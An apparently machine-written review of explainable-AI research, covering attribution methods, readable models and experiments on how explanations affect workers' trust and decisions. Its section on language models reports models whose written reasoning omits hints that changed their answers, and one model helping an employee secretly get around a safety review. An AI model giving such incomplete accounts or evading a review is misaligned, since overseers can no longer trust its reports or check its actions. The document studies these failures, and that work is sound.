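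A counterfactual is true of the model as long as the software has run the model on the changed inputs. But it is only one of many, and a technician who is shown only the change in temperature will not learn that normal vibration would also have prevented the warning. Which change the software shows depends on how its designers chose to measure the size of a change. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person. One refused applicant may find it easy to pay off $1,000 of debt, while another could more easily find a better-paid job. Rudin also doubts that counterfactuals help people take account of facts that are missing from the database.

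Another approach is to show the worker similar past cases. The software measures how similar the current case is to every stored case and displays the closest few with their outcomes. The technician might see five earlier machines with similar readings, four of which failed within a week. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) compares this with medicine and law, where practitioners check their decisions against earlier cases.

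The faithfulness of such examples depends on how the system makes its predictions. A nearest-neighbour model predicts the most common outcome among the closest cases, so the examples on the screen are the whole basis of the prediction. If a neural network makes the prediction and a separate program looks up the examples, the network may have treated those cases quite differently, though the technician would see the same five machines either way.

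### Heatmaps

Images have too many inputs for a bar chart, so the software colours the picture instead. The simplest method calculates the gradient, which is how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, and highlights the pixels with the largest values. GradCAM makes a similar calculation at a late stage of the network, after the network has condensed the image into larger regions. A radiologist, for example, would see the scan with a bright patch over part of one lung.

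The patch shows which part of the scan affected the output, but not how. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky produced almost the same heatmap for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Heatmaps can still reveal some mistakes. Zech and colleagues found that a network for reading X-rays was using the word "portable" on the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine, not anything about the patient's body. Even Rudin accepts that a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this.

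Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the learned numbers in trained networks with random ones, layer by layer, until none of the learned numbers were left. A faithful heatmap should change a great deal as this happens. Gradient and GradCAM maps did, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture and needs no training.

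Some methods gave mixed results. With one of them, Integrated Gradients, the map still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers scrambled several of the model's layers, but it no longer matched the original map on which pixels counted for or against the answer. Someone judging the map by eye could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

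*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions how much the scrambling test shows about any one method. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, almost any map will highlight the object. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained different networks to identify one or the other. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test by highlighting the object each network was trained to identify, so the method has some use. But a plausible heatmap is still weak evidence that a network has learned anything, especially when the picture contains only one obvious object.

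### When methods disagree

Software developers can choose among many attribution methods, and the choice affects what workers see. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 often found that the results disagreed. One described a refused loan where the applicant's bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another.

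Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and several based on gradients. For a model that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Agreement was worse for a model that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the eleven most important words had the same rank in both explanations. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods that scored individual pixels hardly agreed (0.001).

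The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they define importance differently. In the machine example, heat accounts for 10 points if the software adds it to the base risk, 30 points if the software removes it from the full set of readings, and 20 points by the Shapley formula. All three figures are correct, but a technician who sees only one cannot tell which definition of importance it is based on.

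When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of the answers relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would spare workers some confusion, but two methods that agree can both be misleading.

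*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that widely used attribution methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a neural network behaves. The proof does not show that this usually happens. Developers can also build explanations to win trust that a system does not deserve.

### Readable models instead of explanations

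Rudin concludes that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that if an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. One that matches the model's output in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the worker cannot tell which.

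Even an explanation that always matches the model's output may give the wrong reasons. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she has studied, so a second model could reproduce many of the predictions using race. An explanation based on the second model would attribute a defendant's high score to his race, although the original model never used it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it claimed that COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts, depended on race.

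For data in tables with meaningful columns, Rudin rejects the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. Three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

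Recent comparisons mostly support her on tabular data. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six types of model on 40 datasets by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random case in which the event happened than to a random case in which it did not. The explainable boosting machine, a modern additive model, averaged 0.919. LightGBM and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees and are much harder to read, both averaged 0.917. On the 24 real-world datasets, LightGBM was ahead, but by only about 0.001. Two much more compact models, short enough to take in quickly, scored slightly lower, averaging 0.911 and 0.905.

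A firm may still have to try several readable methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 of them on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics were of little help in predicting which method would do well on it. Methods designed to produce very short models took significantly longer to train.

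Readable models have a clearer disadvantage when inputs interact. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by complex interactions. In the example of the failing machine, a model that added the separate effects of vibration and heat to the base risk would predict 40% when both were present, not 60%. A developer could add a term for the combination, but a model with hundreds of such terms would not be readable in practice. These comparisons also cover only data in tables. Rudin argues that developers can make image models partly readable without losing accuracy, but a scorecard cannot summarise a contract or draft a reply to a customer.

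*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that post-hoc explanations can be useful even though they are approximations. It points out that scientists learn from simplified models that are strictly false, and that doctors rely on colleagues' explanations even though people often cannot describe how they really reached a judgement. It argues that an explanation should be judged by whether it helps a doctor predict how the system's output would change if the patient's data were different.

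This argument is a good answer to the claim that an imperfect explanation is worthless, but it does not show that any particular explanation is good enough. The comparison with colleagues also has limits, since a doctor can question a colleague and learns over the years when to discount what they say. Oh makes a similar defence of explanations in scientific research, where they can suggest hypotheses for researchers to test, but a nurse cannot run an experiment before deciding whether to move her patient. Hatherley and colleagues give her employer little reason to prefer a black box when a readable model matches it. Their case is strongest where no readable model performs as well, as with most work on images and text.

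### Reasons written by a language model

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write explanations in ordinary sentences. When a user asks for a decision with reasons, the model produces both by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Reasons written after the answer cannot have influenced it. The model may instead write out its reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text can affect the answer, because the model generates each new word from those before it, but it is not a record of the calculations inside the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation can itself change the answer and sometimes make it less accurate.

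*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not influence it. In its example, a model chooses between two applicants for a nursing job, a compassionate 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with good problem-solving skills. If the model favours the woman partly because of her sex, but its explanation mentions only her skills, the explanation is incomplete, and a recruiter who reads it would have no reason to suspect bias.

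An unfaithful reason may still be a good reason for a decision, but it is a poor guide to what will happen next. Hatherley and colleagues imagine a manager who says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money when he is really worried about his own role. Lack of money may well justify the decision, but if a colleague finds the money, the manager will still reject the proposal.

To measure how much language models leave out of their explanations, researchers often ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C when the hint is present, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. When Chen and colleagues did this in 2025, the reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

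Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the same test to 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. The average was 53.9% when the hint was the user's own opinion. Such hints are common at work, where an employee who asks whether an invoice is in order has often already said that it looks fine to her. The percentages are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

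Many models produce a long stretch of working before the final answer, and it also matters which of the two the employee sees. In a simple keyword search, Young found that the working mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the answer did in only 28.6%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. Only the working mentioned the hint in 55.4% of them, and neither text did in 11.8%, so someone who read only the answers would have missed its influence in about two-thirds of cases.

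Planted hints are an artificial test, and a model could pass it while leaving out more ordinary influences. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used more natural cases. They asked 18 models for decisions with explanations, for example on whether an employee was likely to leave her company soon. They then asked other AI models to predict what each model would decide about a similar person who differed in one or two respects. Some of these predictions came with access to the first explanation and some without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

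gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with one, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The gains in the study ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decided. The models' own explanations were also more useful than those that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. This suggests that they were more than plausible guesses that any outsider could have made.

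However, some explanations were badly misleading. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led every predicting model to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It chose not to steer, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to steer. Misleading explanations did not mainly involve sensitive characteristics. In an income-prediction task, they were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when sex or race did.

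Examining the model's internal activity instead of its text may not avoid the problem. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools for doing this. An AI system was given the tools and had to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. None of the tools improved the system's predictions. They often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them.

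Karvonen and colleagues had more success by simply changing the prompt and running the model again. Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers replaced the labels "max" and "min" in the code with "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30, which showed that the labels had been misleading it. In another case, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review, and the researchers traced this to a line in its standing instructions about being direct, honest and bold. Employees do not usually see such instructions, so they could not have found the cause themselves. Each full investigation cost $1–2, cheap enough for an employer to check a sample of cases, but not for a worker to check every recommendation she receives.

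## What controlled experiments find about explanations

An accurate explanation of a model may not help the people who see it. They may skip it, misunderstand it, or be reassured just because the system offers one. To test whether explanations help, researchers show them to some people and not to others, then compare how much the groups trust the system and how well they decide.

### Effects on trust

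People who find an AI system more explainable tend to trust it more, but the link is weak. In a meta-analysis of 90 studies, Atf and Lewis found an average correlation of 0.196 (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218), so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call this correlation moderate in their abstract, but in the body they class anything from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak.

Results also vary widely around this average. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, meaning that about 78% of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Judging by the spread they report, the true correlation could be close to zero in one setting and nearly 0.4 in another.

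The correlation also doesn't prove that explanations cause trust. The studies varied in design, and most relied on questionnaires. An employee who already likes a system may rate it as both easy to understand and trustworthy. Trust can also come from something other than an explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents tried a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of how the tool worked, but it had little effect on whether they intended to use the tool. They trusted it mainly because researchers had built it rather than a company. The explanation covered what Lee and See call process, but the residents' trust depended mainly on what they call purpose.

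There is little evidence about professionals. Rosenbacke (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found only ten studies that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five studies, did not clearly change in three, and rose or fell depending on the explanation in two. Of the five positive studies, one had ten doctors and another did not report how many clinicians took part. The largest, by Liu and colleagues, surveyed 295 doctors in Taiwan and found that those who considered an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it, which is only a correlation.

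Gaube and colleagues, whose study is also in the review, asked 223 doctors to read X-rays with or without marks on the image as explanations. The marks had little or no effect on trust, but they helped doctors without specialist training in radiology diagnose more accurately. Radiologists showed no clear benefit.

Some of the trust that explanations create has little to do with their content. In a social psychology experiment, Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let them go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information.

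In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried something similar with a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. They asked 30 people to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw real ones, which described how the app used age, weight and height to calculate calories, and how certain a recommendation was. The other ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed these details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

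Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of those who saw empty explanations and all ten of those who saw real ones. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

The groups of ten were too small to give reliable figures, and all the participants had a background in IT. The empty explanations also had some content. One said the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it, and the four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for their mother. Still, a rise in trust scores after an employer adds explanations doesn't by itself show that staff have learned anything about the system. Eiband and colleagues suggest comparing real explanations with both empty ones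 and none, much as drug trials use a placebo.

Explanations can also lower trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people use an image classifier whose explanations either made sense to a human or did not. People who saw the explanations that made little sense underestimated the system's accuracy, even though they had watched it work. But how sensible an explanation looks is not a reliable guide to how good the model is. Adebayo and colleagues showed that a heatmap can look plausible when the network behind it does no better than chance.

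### Effects on decisions

Haag combined 27 articles to test whether explanations improve decisions. In the tasks studied, people chose between set answers, such as whether a review was fake. The analysis compares people who had an AI with explanations to people who had no help, and to people who had an AI without explanations. The table shows the standardised mean differences in accuracy. A positive number means that people who had an AI with explanations were more accurate.

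| Comparison | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI against AI without explanations | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Feature attribution against AI without explanations | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar cases against AI without explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
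| Counterfactuals against AI without explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the AI's advice rather than its explanations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who gets AI advice with explanations scores higher than about 70% of people with no help, but higher than only about 54% of people who get the advice alone. If explanations had no effect, the second figure would be 50%.

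The true effect may be even smaller. Haag rated each study for flaws such as unclear random assignment or removing participants after the experiment had begun. The apparent benefit of explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07, with an interval that includes zero. The differences between types of explanation could be due to chance.

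Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had also found an average effect of 0.07, using nine articles. Haag's analysis includes some of the same studies, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent. Schemmer and colleagues also estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. Explanations could therefore help a good deal or do real damage in a particular job, which an employer might miss by reading only the average.

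The correlation Atf and Lewis found between explainability and trust equals an SMD of about 0.4 by a standard conversion, more than four times Haag's estimate for accuracy. The comparison is rough because the two analyses cover different studies, but it suggests that explanations increase trust more than they improve decisions.

### Following the AI when it is wrong

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a more worrying reason for an average effect near zero than people ignoring explanations. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same with book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions, so people could gain by working out when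 to follow it.

Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by one of the researchers.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was also better than the AI alone. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer left accuracy almost unchanged, at 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

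But the overall figures hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of two percentage points on those would offset a loss of ten points on the other eight.

The logic questions suggest how this happens. The researcher prepared a plausible argument for every possible answer, and participants saw the one for the answer the AI gave. When the AI was wrong, participants read a plausible argument for a wrong answer. Most explanation software likewise gives reasons for the model's output, whether it is right or wrong.

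Explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy on the book reviews by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this was because most people could spot those mistakes themselves and relied on the AI less after seeing a few. If so, explanations are least dangerous on tasks that people can already do well without the AI.

Participants still liked some of the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw explanations made of phrases picked out by a researcher found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. A firm that relied on a staff survey would have judged these explanations a success, even though the people who saw them were not significantly more accurate.

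Earlier experiments gave more encouraging results because the AI in them was much better at the task than the people. Bansal and colleagues list eight in which AI with explanations improved people's results, and in all eight the AI would have done better by itself. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI and its explanations, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. In a task like this, anything that gets people to follow the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even an explanation with no useful information.

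*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has a more extreme version of the same weakness. Explanations made participants more accurate, but all the advice they saw was correct, so the experiment could not have revealed overreliance.

*New UMUAI Paper*, from Cau and Spano's research group CG3HCI, summarises their 2025 experiment, in which 288 people decided on loan applications with an AI's help. Explanations that listed the important inputs did not improve accuracy. Counterfactual explanations, which tell a refused applicant what to change, led people to rely on the AI more, although people found them harder to understand. Such explanations may be poorly suited to judging whether the AI was right to refuse the applicant.

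### Seeing how the model works

Using readable models, as Rudin advises, avoids unfaithful explanations but doesn't guarantee that people will use the model well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight and added a fixed amount for each, such as $350,000 for every bathroom. Some participants could see the formula, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and, for all the ordinary ones, the same predictions.

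People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. In the first experiment, they also said they were more confident in it than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than that group's were. On ordinary apartments, they would have been more accurate on average if they had simply copied the model.

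The researchers then included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's prediction was much too high. Anyone looking at the formula could see why. Yet people who saw the formula corrected the prediction less than people who did not. The same thing happened in a second experiment, which used prices closer to those in the rest of the United States.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who were busy with the formula didn't notice how unusual the apartment was. In another experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference between the formula and the black box essentially disappeared. People with the formula also corrected errors better when they had made their own estimates before seeing the model. Other researchers have tested this approach as a remedy on its own.

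The formula showed exactly how the model worked, so unfaithful explanations cannot account for these results. People need to know that a case is unusual before they can use what they know about the model. One radiologist told Lee and colleagues that he wanted this kind of help, a warning about unusual scans.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Doctors should be better at recognising a bad explanation in their own field than online workers are likely to be with beer reviews or apartments. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether they were. The researchers showed clinicians descriptions of nine hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (Physician's Weekly, 2023). The clinicians assessed two of the patients without AI to give a baseline.

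Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard AI model's predictions with explanations. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and explanations did not prevent this drop.

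The explanations were heatmaps, which revealed the problem by highlighting irrelevant features, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. For example, when a model was biased about patients over 80, the heatmaps highlighted low bone density, which has nothing to do with whether a patient has pneumonia. But the clinicians still had to work out what the model had detected in the highlighted area and whether it mattered. Regulators have suggested explanations as a protection against faulty models, and this experiment is direct evidence against relying on them for that.

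Naiseh and colleagues found a similar pattern among 41 doctors and pharmacists who assessed chemotherapy prescriptions. Rosenbacke reports that they were more inclined to accept an AI's recommendations when these came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations. In an earlier study by the same team, some clinicians skipped explanations that seemed long, repetitive or irrelevant. Others misunderstood them or read them only to find support for what they already thought.

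Heatmaps may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three stages in that order, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

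### Explanations written by language models

A language model can cite the documents behind its explanations, which might make mistakes easier to catch. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues tested this in *Show me the evidence* (2026) with 208 online workers. Each assessed eight claims, for example that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of what made the certainty higher or lower, and a third got no explanation. Everyone could open the two documents the model had used. For each claim, they could accept the model's verdict or decide that more research was needed.

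| Group | Accepted the verdict when it was right | Accepted the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| No reasons | 72.8% | 35.5% |

People were fairly good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, but the explanations did not significantly change how often they accepted either, and did not affect trust. Participants without explanations may have found reasons in the documents instead, since they opened all of them 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. Participants with explanations thus partly relied on a summary instead of checking the evidence, which works only if the summary is right.

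People who used the documents more trusted the AI less (a correlation of −0.29), while people who used the explanations more trusted it more (0.26). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". An employer who aims only to raise trust might therefore get staff who check less. However, the experiment made it easy to be cautious, because participants could choose more research without having to do it, as a fact-checker with a deadline would.

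Warren and colleagues report that, across all participants, people with more trust followed the AI more often, but that within each of the three groups, people with more trust followed it less often (correlations of −0.17 to −0.35). These findings are very unlikely to both be right, because the groups did not differ clearly in trust or in how often they followed the AI.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised quiz tournaments for 23 expert players, some of whom had appeared on national game shows. Each team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two AI systems, with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer.

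The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7% of the time. That is slightly better than the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two AI answers. When their first answer was right, they switched to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time. This rose to over 10% when both AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

Gor and colleagues watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave for revising their answers. Agreement between the AI systems accounted for 54.8% of these revisions and explanations for only 4.4%.

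They also looked for features of an explanation that predicted whether the AI was right or whether players would choose its answer. The best signs of a right answer were that the explanation showed an understanding of the question and that its reasoning was coherent, as rated by a language model. Players' choices were more closely tied to whether the explanation contained quotations and used words similar to those in the question. Citing evidence was the only feature among the best predictors of both. The explanations were not randomly assigned, so players may have chosen answers with quotations for another reason, such as an easier question. But the result fits with those of Nourani and colleagues and of Eiband and colleagues, whose participants also judged systems partly by how their explanations looked.

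### Objections to these experiments

Defenders of explanations can object that most of this evidence comes from crowd workers doing short tasks with early methods. Gor and colleagues argue that crowd workers doing unfamiliar tasks reveal little about how experts fit AI into work they know well. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment spent about 17 seconds on each review and had no reason to care how the AI tended to behave, since they would never use it again.

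The studies of clinicians partly address the objection about crowd workers. Jabbour and colleagues tested hospital staff on problems from their own field, and explanations still did not protect them from the AI's errors. But the clinicians only read descriptions of patients and could not examine anyone, order a test or ask a colleague.

Most of the studies in Haag's analysis used post-hoc explanations, which may not have been faithful, and very few used readable models. Better methods or newer language models might give better results. The quiz tournaments used language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are already well behind the best ones. Yet people also failed to catch errors when a researcher had written the explanation or when they could see the model's whole formula. A more fluent language model might even make errors harder to catch by writing a more convincing case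 for a wrong answer.

The objection that the tasks were short is harder to dismiss. A nurse who reads a system's explanations every day for a year might learn that it gives too much weight to a fast pulse in anxious patients, and start to discount those warnings. A half-hour experiment cannot detect this kind of learning. Haag also had to leave out studies in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, to help them with the next one. Haag measured accuracy but not speed or mental effort, and an explanation that left accuracy unchanged but halved decision time would be valuable to most employers. Field experiments are a better way to look for such benefits.

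## Field experiments with explanations at work

Field experiments with explanations have so far produced mixed results. Explanations helped factory inspectors and loan evaluators make better decisions, but did not help people screening proposals for a competition. Staff at a fashion company did worse with a model they could understand than with one they couldn't.

### Explanations that did not improve decisions

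Tapestry, the company behind the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade, employs allocators who decide how many of each product to send to each store. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared two algorithms that advised these allocators. For half of the decisions, the recommendation was a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales, which an allocator can check by hand. For the other half, it came from a machine-learning model that the allocators could not follow.

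The allocators accepted the complex model's recommendations more often than those of the more transparent average, and performed better with it, which suggests that opacity was not what held them back. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article from MIT's business school, that when allocators overruled the average in situations where the two models performed about equally well, stores ran out of products more often, sold fewer items and took in less money.

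To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions. When the average produced a surprising number, allocators tried to work out where it had come from, and often made up a story that connected past sales to the recommendation. For example, an allocator who expects a store to need six handbags might see a recommendation of twelve, decide that a group of tourists must have bought the extra ones, and send six. She may be right, but someone who knows her stores can make up a story to explain almost any number, and will sometimes dismiss real demand. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, and allocators had no way to do it with the complex model.

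However, the two models differed in more than readability. The simple one averaged the last three weeks of sales, while the complex one used 16 weeks of sales, along with promotions and holidays. An allocator who knew that a promotion had just ended therefore had good reason to doubt the simple model and less reason to doubt the complex one. Looking only at situations in which the models did equally well makes the comparison of sales fairer, but the allocators could not have known in advance which situations those were.

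Allocators also knew that respected peers had helped develop and test the complex model. DeStefano and colleagues think the allocators accepted its advice because this reassured them and because they also had nothing to question. The experiment therefore can't show how much readability alone mattered. A cleaner test would use one model and show only some people how it works, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with apartment prices. Their participants made the opposite mistake, correcting a bad prediction less when they could see the formula. Perhaps the allocators overruled the readable model more because they had their own theories about each store, while few of the online participants would have had any about New York apartments.

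*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 proposals and made 3,002 decisions about which should go on to the next round. OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal, and using only this model avoided the problem of comparing two models. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, the AI's recommendation alone, or its recommendation with written reasons.

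*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), the latest version of the study, gives the least encouraging results for explanations. Recommendations without reasons brought screeners' decisions closer to those of an independent expert panel, but recommendations with reasons did not, even though screeners followed them more often. The reasons did the most harm when GPT-4 wrongly recommended rejection, because screeners who read them were more likely to follow the recommendation and so rejected more proposals that the panel would have kept.

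According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the technology firm Okoone's summary of the study, screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time whether or not they saw its reasons. Those working without AI made the same choice as GPT-4 54% of the time. The recommendation alone was enough to produce most of the agreement. The reasons mainly affected rejections, and overall agreement figures alone would not have shown this.

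An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, suggests that written reasons persuade people when the criteria are matters of opinion. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal on subjective grounds, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they saw its reasons. Seeing the reasons made no significant difference when the grounds were factual. The effects were much the same for the 72 screeners with ties to MIT Solve, whom the researchers counted as experts, as for the other 156.

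GPT-4's reasons were plausible arguments for its recommendation, but Lane and colleagues stress that these reasons did not reveal how the model had reached it. We can therefore learn little from the result about faithful explanations, which would show the model's actual reasoning. The result is still relevant to work, because chatbots give employees written reasons of this kind.

The experiment's main weakness is that it judged quality by the opinions of four experts, and a screener who disagreed with them about an untested idea was not necessarily wrong. One important result also changed between versions of the paper. The 2025 version found that both groups with AI did better than people working alone, while the 2026 version found an improvement only for recommendations without reasons. Both versions found that adding reasons made screeners more likely to follow the recommendation but did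 not improve quality over the recommendation alone.

### Explanations that helped

In another experiment, loan evaluators assessed applications with an algorithm and used its explanations to decide when to disagree with it (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025, *The Power of Disagreement*). Evaluators had either limited or rich information about applicants, and either saw the algorithm's reasons or did not, which made four conditions. Evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone, by an amount that depended on the condition.

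The algorithm was already very accurate, so there was little room for improvement. Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Seeing the reasons made evaluators better at choosing when to disagree with the algorithm, though not much more likely to do so.

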